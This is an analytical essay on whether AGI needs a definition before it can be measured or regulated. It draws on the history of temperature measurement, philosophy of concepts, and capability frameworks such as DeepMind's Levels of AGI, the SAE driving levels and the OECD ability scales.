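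Geach's objection shows that people can know a good deal about intelligence without defining it. Everyone can agree, for instance, that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a worm. Such agreement is less helpful for setting a threshold, which matters most for cases where people disagree. Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about whether today's language models are AGI, and neither could convince the other by pointing to examples, because they disagree about how to classify those examples.

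### Definitions and advice in a wargame

Definitions may also affect what people advise a government to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants had to recommend a course of action to the American president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

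Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, and that judgement depended on their definition of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

Sarma and colleagues cite the exercise as a direct demonstration that recommendations "varied dramatically" with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Predd and colleagues themselves report a weaker finding and do not give the size of any effect. Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their review's prose, then checked it. Participants who worried more about falling behind China favoured speeding up American progress or countering China's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of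 the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercises were guided discussions, not controlled experiments, so someone who already favoured drastic action may have chosen a definition of AGI to suit it.

An agreed definition would probably have removed some of the confusion in the room, but it would not have shown whether the company's claim was true. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, which would require people who could test the system.

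### Starting with a test

Alan Turing declined to define thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that if ordinary usage determined what "think" means, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People who disagreed about what thinking is could still agree on the result of the game.

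Turing's approach worked well as long as the imitation game was difficult. But *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) points out that developers were able to build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike inner workings people had hoped for. Many observers concluded that the test was inadequate, which they could do only because they still had at least a rough idea of what they had wanted it to detect.

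### How people learned to measure temperature

Temperature is perhaps the best example of a quantity that was measured before it was well defined. Investigators used instruments to compare degrees of heat for more than two centuries before anyone had a satisfactory definition, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo, retelling Chang's account in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, observes that a good deal had to become stable before anyone could put a number on "how hot".

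People first judged temperature by touch, which is usually enough to tell which of two bowls of water is hotter. In the early seventeenth century, investigators built thermoscopes, glass tubes without a numbered scale in which the level of a liquid moved with heat. They had reason to trust a thermoscope because it mostly agreed with touch, and they could then use it to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives only one reading.

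To number a thermometer's scale, its maker needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. People proposed the heat of the human body, the melting of butter and the air in deep cellars. Boiling water was better, but its boiling point changes with air pressure and even with the material of the pot. Investigators discovered these variations before they had an agreed scale, since even a thermoscope, which has no numbers, can show that water boils hotter in one pot than in another. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, where readings were steadier.

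The next difficulty was what to do between the fixed points. A maker could mark 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divide the distance into equal parts, but this gives correct readings only if the liquid expands evenly. Different liquids gave different answers. NYU lecture notes on the book reproduce Chang's figures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
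| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Heating each liquid and checking whether it expanded by the same amount for every degree couldn't show which liquid was right, because the check requires already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). To measure one quantity using another, you need to know the law that connects them, and you can't test that law without an independent measurement of the first quantity.

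In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on one already known to be accurate. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, reasoned that the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to reading 50. The method was sensible, but it assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and nobody could verify that without a reliable thermometer.

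In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities. Two thermometers that give different readings for the same oven cannot both be right, whatever temperature is. Regnault could therefore reject mercury for precise work and adopt air without any theory of heat.

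Temperature was given a theoretical definition only after thermometers were already in use. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed defining it by the performance of an ideal heat engine, so that it would no longer depend on any particular substance. He later revised the proposal. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule treated gas thermometers as an approximation, calculated how far real gases depart from the ideal, and corrected the readings. They had to use uncorrected thermometers to get the data for these corrections. The circularity was not vicious, because the initial errors were small and the corrected readings could be used to make better corrections.

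Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In the HPS Podcast's summary, inquiry begins from an imperfect position, not a solid foundation, and people use its results to correct that position.

### Whether intelligence is like temperature

Chang's account shows that people can sometimes measure a property before they define it. The same may not be true of intelligence, because the investigators in that account had several advantages that people who test AI lack.

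The first people to measure temperature began with an ordering that nearly everyone shared, since most people who touch the same two bowls agree about which is hotter. There is some agreement like this about AI. Few would deny that the best current language models are more intelligent than those of 2019. But people disagree about whether Deep Blue was more intelligent than a small program that learns simple games, and it isn't clear what observation would settle it.

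Thermometer makers also found better fixed points than body heat, which early makers had used. "Human level" resembles body heat in that it is familiar and always available but differs from one person to another, and people differ far more in mental ability than in body heat. An average adult, a well-educated adult and the world's best specialist would give three quite different points on a scale.

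AI tests also differ from thermometers because developers know which tests matter and can adapt their systems to them. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark but are not necessarily useful for anything else. A test that tracked an ability well last year may track it poorly this year because developers have been using it as a target.

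Different thermometers turned out to measure one property, which thermodynamics could explain. Different intelligence tests may measure several abilities that happen to go together in people. If so, no correction would make the tests agree.

Regnault's method applies to AI testing better than the rest of the history of thermometry does. A testing body could write two versions of an exam to the same specification, publish one and keep the other secret. If a model scored 90% on the published version and 50% on the secret one, the testers would not need a theory of intelligence to know that something was wrong with the published test or with how the developer had prepared for it. Similar scores would not prove that either version measured intelligence, but testers could at least discard tests whose versions gave conflicting scores.

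The comparison with temperature also works better for a single, narrow ability. To measure how well a system finds software flaws, testers can count the flaws it finds, check that they are real and repeat the test on new software. This may be one reason some people who work on policy prefer to describe advanced AI by its particular abilities. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a workshop whose participants thought definitions tied to benchmarks were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate substantial parts of research and development, work on its own over long periods, or affect military outcomes.

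The history of thermometers also suggests how much definition a rule needs. If an eighteenth-century town had forbidden brewers to heat a vat above 50 degrees, a brewer with a mercury thermometer would have stopped at 50. His neighbour, with an alcohol thermometer, would have read 44 at the same heat and thought he had six degrees to spare. The town could have solved this by writing "50 degrees by a mercury thermometer" into the rule. It needed this operational definition to enforce the limit fairly, but it did not need the theoretical definition of temperature that Thomson later provided.

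### Concepts that people revise and concepts they dispute

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap used temperature as an example of explication. He distinguished three kinds of concept: those that classify things, such as "warm", those that compare them, such as "warmer", and those that measure them, such as "temperature". Measuring concepts are the most informative, but a rule may not need one. A ban needs only a concept that separates forbidden systems from permitted ones, while a fee that rises with a system's intelligence would need a measurement.

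An explication can also differ greatly from ordinary usage. In another of Carnap's examples, people once used "fish" for any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept because they could make many more general statements about cold-blooded animals with gills than about all animals that live in water. They did not have to show that the old usage was false. An explication of "intelligence" could likewise leave out creativity or wisdom.

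In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. For Bridgman, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, even if they give the same numbers where both methods work. This view is called operationalism, and Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever the tests measure applies the same idea to psychology.

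The NYU notes set out four attitudes to the disagreeing thermometers. An operationalist would conclude that the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers define three different temperatures. A simple conventionalist would choose any one of the thermometers as the standard, and a more sophisticated one would choose whichever makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist would insist that there is one real temperature and at most one of the thermometers measures it correctly.

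The standard objection to operationalism is that it multiplies concepts and rules out improvement. If "temperature" means the reading on a mercury thermometer, then Regnault's method measured a different property and could not be a better way of measuring temperature. Likewise, if a statute defined AGI as passing a certain exam and an agency later wrote a harder one, a strict operationalist could not call the second exam a better test of AGI, because it would define a new property under the old name. The agency can avoid this problem by using the exam to decide cases and keeping a separate, looser description of what the exam is for.

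All this assumes that people could eventually agree on what they are trying to measure. The philosopher W. B. Gallie doubted that they always can. In 1956 he described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people keep disputing even though they are not confused and have no prospect of settling the matter with evidence. This is partly because the words express approval. Calling a country a democracy both describes and praises its institutions, so people who value different things about democracy will apply the word differently.

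"Intelligence" has some of the same features. The word is a compliment, it covers many different abilities, and people keep revising its meaning as new cases appear. Continued dispute is not always bad. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disagreement about privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. If intelligence is contested in this way, anyone who insists on agreement before regulation will wait forever. But legislatures can act without agreement, as they do on privacy and the environment.

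### When the rule itself uses the word

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a definition has to come first when rules or contracts refer to AGI by name. If a licence lapses or a regulation takes effect when someone builds AGI, nobody can say whether that has happened until somebody has fixed what the word means and who certifies it. His claim is narrower than his title suggests, because he does not extend it to research on whether AI systems deceive people or have dangerous abilities, which can go ahead without anyone deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

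To show how much can depend on the choice of definition, he wrote a claim that he thinks captures a common argument: today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against several definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could hold under a definition that required only better performance on a chosen set of tasks. It did not hold under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which also refers to a well-educated adult, because the systems had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Nor did it hold under Chollet's definition, because the best entry in a 2025 competition on his puzzles solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the claim could not be settled because there was too little evidence about jobs. The same facts therefore gave different answers under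 different definitions, although newer systems would have to be assessed again.

Aguilera Briones does not offer a definition of his own. He proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition is fit for deciding such cases in public:

1. **Operationalizability.** Can people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result? A definition that no system could fail is one that no system can pass.
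2. **Generality.** Does the definition either fix a wide range of fields in advance or require success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system? It does badly if a company can choose the tasks after seeing where its model is strong.
3. **Explicitness on autonomy.** Does it state whether a system has to set its own goals or may simply respond to instructions? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
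4. **Reference standard.** If the system has to do better than people, which people, and at what?
5. **Procedural stability.** Does the same rule give comparable results over time, so that an old score still means something after a revision?

He marked each definition high, partial or low on each criterion and chose not to add up the marks, because a total would hide the differences he wanted to show. One row of his table is a composite he wrote to represent loose claims about "human-level performance". Another is *Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind scale on which leading chatbots had ranked as "Emerging".

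| Definition | Testable | General | Explicit on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans on a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

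No definition gets the highest mark on every criterion. Chollet's gets a lower mark for stability because the second version of his benchmark was harder than the first, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. His definition gets the same marks as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although his measures how efficiently a system learns and theirs measures how broad its abilities are. A legislator choosing between these two would still have to decide which property the law should track.

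The marks also depend on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones chose criteria for issuing public verdicts, and he acknowledges that a definition meant to trigger early protective measures could reasonably tolerate more false alarms. A safety agency might therefore prefer a vaguer definition that catches dangerous systems to a precise one that misses some.

### Who controls the definition

A definition can do well on all five criteria and still be controlled by a company that profits from the result. Aguilera Briones therefore adds an audit, which he reports in words and does not score. It records who wrote the definition, who gains or loses from the results of applying it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. He does not treat an interest as proof of error. But he thinks definitions of AGI call for the same caution as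 a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people would be right to hesitate over even if they found no technical fault in it. When he applied the audit to AI companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, he found that an interested party had written each one, though the arrangements for outside checks and revisions varied.

He uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean the ability of a country's institutions to dispute, certify and revise the definitions that govern it, while being accountable to the public. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their contract when its AGI condition no longer suited them, but a country that had copied a foreign definition into its own rules would have had no say in the renegotiation. He is especially concerned with Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment.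 Those countries mostly adopt definitions, benchmarks and readiness rankings written elsewhere, and may then spend public money on improving their scores.

Aguilera Briones prefers a shared definition of AGI to a separate one for each country, because it makes systems easier to compare across borders and saves small states the expense of maintaining a standard. But he wants each country to be able to work out what the shared definition assumes, object to it and decline a revision. He would not be satisfied if a government transferred control of the definition from a foreign laboratory to a favoured company at home, because the public would still be unable to challenge it.

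This part of the argument is persuasive as a list of questions to ask about any definition. The claim that using the framework would help is less well supported, since no country has used it yet and there is no evidence that it would lead to better rules. The scoring is even weaker evidence. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, gave the marks and composed the test claim himself, and he says nobody has checked whether a second person would give the same marks. Someone else might well give Hendrycks and colleagues a lower mark for testability, because it is unknown whether scores on human mental tests mean the same thing for a machine. Aguilera Briones accepts that uncertainty but keeps the high mark because independent people could repeat the procedure. He also discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas.

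### Whether to stop using the word

One way to avoid having to define AGI is to stop writing rules about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend something similar for research, where they think AGI should no longer be the field's single guiding goal. They argue that because researchers share the word, they can seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and can put off hard choices. "General", for example, may mean that a system does many different tasks, that it copes with tasks it has never seen, or that it accepts many kinds of data, and each meaning calls for different research. They want researchers to state specific goals instead, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them.

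They consider the reply that the field only needs a better definition, and concede that some attempts, including *Levels of AGI*, avoid some of the problems. Their main answer is that "AGI" has acquired a cultural significance that no definition can remove. However carefully a researcher defines it, readers will bring their own hopes and fears to it, and companies can take advantage of that.

This argument works better against a slogan than against a legal term. Drafters can define "covered system" however they like, and a court will apply that definition whatever the public takes the term to mean. Although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define AGI, they ask for more precise definitions of everything that would replace it. Their disagreement with those who want a definition first is more about which terms are worth defining than about whether definitions matter.

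Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI has no threshold worth marking. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion showed clearly that the bomb worked and had immediate effects. They expect people to disagree about whether a company has built AGI, and they expect its effects to depend on decades of slower work as firms redesign their products, retrain their staff and change their procedures.

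They see the many definitions of AGI as a symptom of a deeper problem. People care about AGI because of its possible effects on the world, but have to define it by a system's properties, which are only loosely connected to those effects. They divide existing definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each. Definitions based on effects, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world as much as the system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test could reveal. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are very hard to apply because nobody can observe those workings well. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful.

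Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is fairly convincing for economic policy, where a government can watch employment and wages and respond as they change. Even there, the pace of change is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity, but that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The argument is weaker for safety, because a dangerous ability can do harm before most businesses have found a use for the system that has it. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that an ability does harm only if people give the system the power to use it, which they can choose not to do. That is a reason to regulate how people use AI, but it does not help much against someone who intends to misuse it.

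Rule-makers can also set a threshold where there is no natural milestone. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday because elections need a cutoff and a birthday is easy to check, even though a person's judgement does not suddenly change that day. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call for early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train much more capable successors, and point out that definitions of AGI do not capture it. One possible trigger comes from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Using this trigger would not require a definition of intelligence, but someone would have to decide what counts as research and how to measure the share that is automated.

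## How definitions are turned into levels

Numbered levels may appeal to an agency that wants to act before anyone has settled what intelligence is, because they require less than measurement does. They need only what Carnap called a comparative concept, such as "warmer". Whoever sets the levels has to decide which of two systems ranks higher, but not by how much.

### What an ordered scale permits

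Statisticians call a scale of this kind ordinal. Places in a race, for example, show that one runner finished ahead of another, but not by how much. The numbers only give the order, so any other rising numbers would work as well. On a five-level scale, relabelling level 5 as level 10 would not change any system's rank.

Anyone who averages levels assumes that the steps between them are equal, but a ranking gives no grounds for assuming this. Suppose system A is at level 3 in both language and vision, while system B is at level 1 in language and level 5 in vision. Both average 3. With the new labels, A still averages 3 but B averages 5.5, although neither system has changed.

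Thresholds don't have this problem. A rule for systems at level 4 or above applies to the same systems whatever numbers the levels are given, and so does a rule that requires level 4 in both language and vision. An ordinal scale is therefore enough for a licence or a ban. Someone still has to show that level 4 is the right threshold, because the order of the levels doesn't show where danger begins.

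### Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed the Google DeepMind scale that ranked the leading chatbots of the time as "Emerging". They circulated it in 2023 and published it in 2024. They examined nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, and drew six principles from them:

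1. **Capabilities, not processes.** A definition should concern what a system can do, not whether it thinks as people do or is conscious.
2. **Generality and performance.** A system has to do many kinds of task and do them well.
3. **Cognitive tasks, not physical ones.** A system doesn't need a robot body, but it does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
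4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system that can do a job counts even if the law or its owner's caution keeps it from doing so.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even if simpler tests are easier to score.
6. **A path, not an endpoint.** There should be several levels, each with its own tests and its own risks.

The second principle gives the scale its shape, a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. Morris and colleagues filled it in as follows in September 2023:

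| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a computer |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
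| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

The placements are out of date because developers replaced the chatbots in the last column long ago. But how Morris and colleagues assigned them still shows which choices decide a system's level.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is one of the easier systems to classify. It does a single, clearly described task, so it belongs in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues judged that it does this task better than the world's top scientists, so it belongs at level 5, and no choice of comparison group could lower it. But the level depends on how the task is described. Someone ranking systems at developing new medicines could not give AlphaFold the same level, because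 predicting a protein's shape is at most one step in that work.

For less outstanding systems, the level can depend on which adults they have to beat. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would test a system's written English against adults who are literate and fluent in the language. But "skilled" can mean several things. A chess program might outperform 95% of people who know the rules but only 40% of tournament players. It would be Expert if everyone who knows the rules counts as skilled, but not even Competent if only tournament players do.

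ChatGPT belongs in the general column, where a system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought it was Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they called it Emerging AGI. That rating depends on which tasks are on the list and how many of them count as "most". Suppose a system is Competent at six tasks on a list of ten. It is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging AGI if "most" means nine out of ten. Its developer could meet the stricter standard without improving the system by persuading the testers to replace three of the failed tasks with three it can do.

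Morris and colleagues left these choices open. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They did not decide whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be mandatory, or whether the people in the comparison may use tools, though they suggested that a fair test of a self-driving car might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. They thought any good benchmark would need a way to add new tasks, but they did not propose one, so they set the levels before anyone had a test that could place a general system on them.

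Rating a system in the scale's narrow column takes very little theory, only a named task and a comparison group. A calculator does arithmetic better than any human, so it would be at level 5 if only capabilities mattered, as the first principle of Morris and colleagues requires. They put it at level 0 because they did not count it as AI. In the general column, they avoided defining intelligence by leaving the choice of tasks for later. Whoever chooses them will need some idea of which abilities belong to general intelligence, or at least a list that other people will accept. Morris and colleagues suggested borrowing categories from psychological theories of intelligence, after checking that the associated tests suit computers.

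The grid helps people who use "AGI" in different senses understand one another. Morris and colleagues say that Agüera y Arcas's definition corresponds roughly to Emerging AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, so people using these definitions could agree on a system's level while disagreeing about whether to call it AGI. A contract would then have to refer to a level instead of "AGI".

A higher level can be more dangerous in some respects and less dangerous in others. Morris and colleagues expected an Expert AGI to displace more workers than a Competent one but to make fewer mistakes. They also warned that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous even at a low general level. Some companies tie their safety levels to particular dangerous abilities rather than to general level.

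Danger also depends on how much people let a system do by itself. Morris and colleagues measure this on a separate scale of autonomy with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but the designer decides which to use. A company could restrict a very capable model to summarising documents when someone asks, which would make it only a consultant. An inspector judging the danger would therefore need to know the model's level of autonomy as well as its AGI level.

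### The levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues cited the levels of driving automation as a precedent for their own. SAE International, an engineering association, sets out the driving levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels run from 0 (no automation) through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to 5 (full automation).

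The levels classify how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 nobody needs to take over while those conditions last, and at level 5 the car can drive in all conditions. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at several levels during a trip.

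SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by the roles that a system's designers intended, which may differ from what people and cars do. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The levels therefore do not rank how well a car drives. If one company's level 4 taxis crashed ten times as often as another's, both fleets would still be at level 4.

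American regulators adopted the levels in September 2016. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining each system's level under SAE's definitions. The federal road safety agency would review their decisions and tell them if it disagreed. This was workable because a manufacturer knows what its design requires the driver to do. It would work much less well for the AGI scale, because a company could determine its system's level only by testing the system against people, and might have a financial interest in the result.

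SAE's levels also impose no requirements on vehicles. The standard is meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", although one of its stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide what their rules should cover. SAE International needed no theory of intelligence to set the levels. It carefully defined what driving consists of, which is plainer than a contested word like "autonomous". The standard advises against using that term and "self-driving", among others.

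Until the 2016 policy, the industry disputed which set of levels to use, partly because some people mistook earlier language from the road safety agency for a competing standard. SAE's 2021 revision still had to clarify what it called "frequently misunderstood concepts". The level numbers don't rate quality or safety, though they are easy to misread that way. A level 3 car could well be more dangerous than a level 2 car if its driver has stopped paying attention by the time she has to take over.

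Another criticism applies to any scale that runs in a single line from human control to machine control. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who observes that a system can combine high automation with high human control. A washing machine, for instance, does all the washing, but its owner chooses the programme and can stop it at any time. Morris and colleagues consider their autonomy scale compatible with this view because it describes how people and AI work together. But the scale still runs from a human doing everything to an AI doing everything, so the criticism partly applies to it.

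### Degrees of generality

The AGI grid has five steps of performance above zero but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is a matter of degree, and that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five grades above a null value:

| Grade | What the system can do | Examples |
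|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several fields that call for different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work successfully in the majority of human cognitive fields | None of the systems graded |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every field | None of the systems graded |

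This is an improvement for some purposes. AlphaGo and a self-driving car would both be narrow on DeepMind's grid, but a car has to cope with a much wider variety of situations than a program that plays one board game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think generality can guide the choice between rules for one industry and rules for many, because problems with a general system can spread from one field to another.

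But the borders between the finer grades depend on how someone divides human activity into fields. A self-driving car plans routes, recognises obstacles and follows traffic law. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat these as one field, but someone else might count three. G.3 and G.4 are even harder to distinguish, because nobody can tell whether a system has mastered a majority of fields without a complete list of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not supply that list, though their grades depend on it more than on a definition of intelligence.

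Generality is one of four properties in their profile of an AI agent. The others are autonomy, which they grade on a scale adapted from SAE's, the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, and efficacy, which is its power to affect its surroundings. They work out efficacy from two ordered scales. One ranks an agent's impact as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and the other ranks its surroundings as simulated, mediated by people, or physical:

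| | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each number equals the row's position plus the column's position, minus one, so a step up in impact has the same weight as a step towards the physical world. A robot with very limited effects on a real building gets the same grade, 3, as an agent with almost complete control of a simulated city. A safety inspector would probably care much more about the robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the grades are a rough guide and that the weights may need to change, but an agency that copied the table into a rule would make the equal weighting legally binding.

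Their profiles also show that a model's level may soon change. If a developer gives a chatbot access to a web browser or connects it to machinery, its efficacy can rise even though the underlying model is the same. A rule based on such a profile would have to apply to the system in use and require a new assessment after a major change.

Grading several properties separately also lets researchers work with a term that has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and organised existing tests under five properties that people associate with agents. Researchers can use such a catalogue without agreeing on how much of each property makes something an agent.

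### Nine scales from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body that advises governments, has divided human ability more finely, into nine scales with five levels each. Four scales cover language, problem solving, creativity and social interaction. A fifth covers knowledge, learning and memory, and a sixth covers critical thinking and how well a system monitors its own thinking. The other three cover vision, handling objects and robot intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI researchers have solved, and level 5 is meant for systems that reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

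The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts built the scales, which 25 researchers then reviewed. The group arranged the levels by how difficult they are for AI and looked for qualitative differences between them. It wanted to base the ratings on tests that both people and machines had taken, but many abilities have no such tests. For those abilities, experts had to judge from competitions, the performance of particular systems and other available evidence.

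In November 2024 the OECD put the best systems at about level 3 in language and vision and level 2 in social interaction. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that these ratings are out of date and promised an update for early 2026. They still show that systems with quite different strengths can get the same level. ChatGPT and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both got level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT was good at remembering earlier exchanges but had no body or sense of identity, whereas AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

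Problem solving was harder to rate. Language models could accept problems in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but could reliably solve only the kinds of problem found at level 1. Older planning programs were better than any human at level 2 problems, but only if someone first put the problem into formal terms. It isn't obvious that a single scale suits problem solving, since a system can be good at accepting problems in everyday words and poor at solving them, or the reverse.

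The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale might serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Ordinal scales can be used this way because the benchmark sets a minimum on each scale without adding scores together. But level 5 doesn't represent the same human standard on every scale. In social interaction it requires "unlimited" social memory, which nobody has. In creativity it requires work comparable to that of world-class creators, while ordinary creativity appears at level 4. Most people would therefore fail a test that required level 5 on every scale. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales refer to average people and others to experts, and it wants to make the comparisons clearer.

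A later use of the scales is more doubtful. The OECD (2026) compared them with the demands of different occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs had the lowest "total gap index", which means they were the most exposed to current AI. If the index adds up differences between levels, as its name suggests, it treats a two-level gap in language as equal to a one-level gap in language plus a one-level gap in vision. That might be acceptable for roughly comparing occupations, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which workers are entitled to retraining money.

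The OECD set its levels without having to define intelligence, but it did have to describe nine abilities, some of which are just as contested. Its experts noted that people have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways. The OECD also had to choose which abilities to include. It drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the first release.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

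In 2023, *Levels of AGI* postponed the question of which abilities to test. Google DeepMind returned to it in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Three people, including Shane Legg, worked on both papers.

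Burnell and colleagues propose to test each faculty in three stages. Testers first give a system a wide range of tasks, which should vary in format and difficulty for humans. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have learned the answers in training, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

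Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, instead of the "skilled adults" of the 2023 scale. This change can make a large difference to a result. Suppose a task tests knowledge of computer code, and 20 people in a sample of 1,000 are programmers. A system that does better than ten of the programmers and all 980 other people outperforms 99% of the sample. The 2023 scale would compare it only with people who have the skill, which would put it at the 50th percentile and rate it Competent. A regulator who reads that a system is "at the 99th percentile" needs to know which group the testers compared it with.

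Burnell and colleagues also don't require a system to beat everyone to meet their highest standard. They describe a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties as able to match almost anyone in the sample, and explain that the uncertainty around the best human score is hard to estimate. This is a problem for level 5 of the older scale, since testing a larger group may always turn up someone better. Percentiles also cannot show whether a system's successor is slightly or vastly better once the system outperforms the whole sample.

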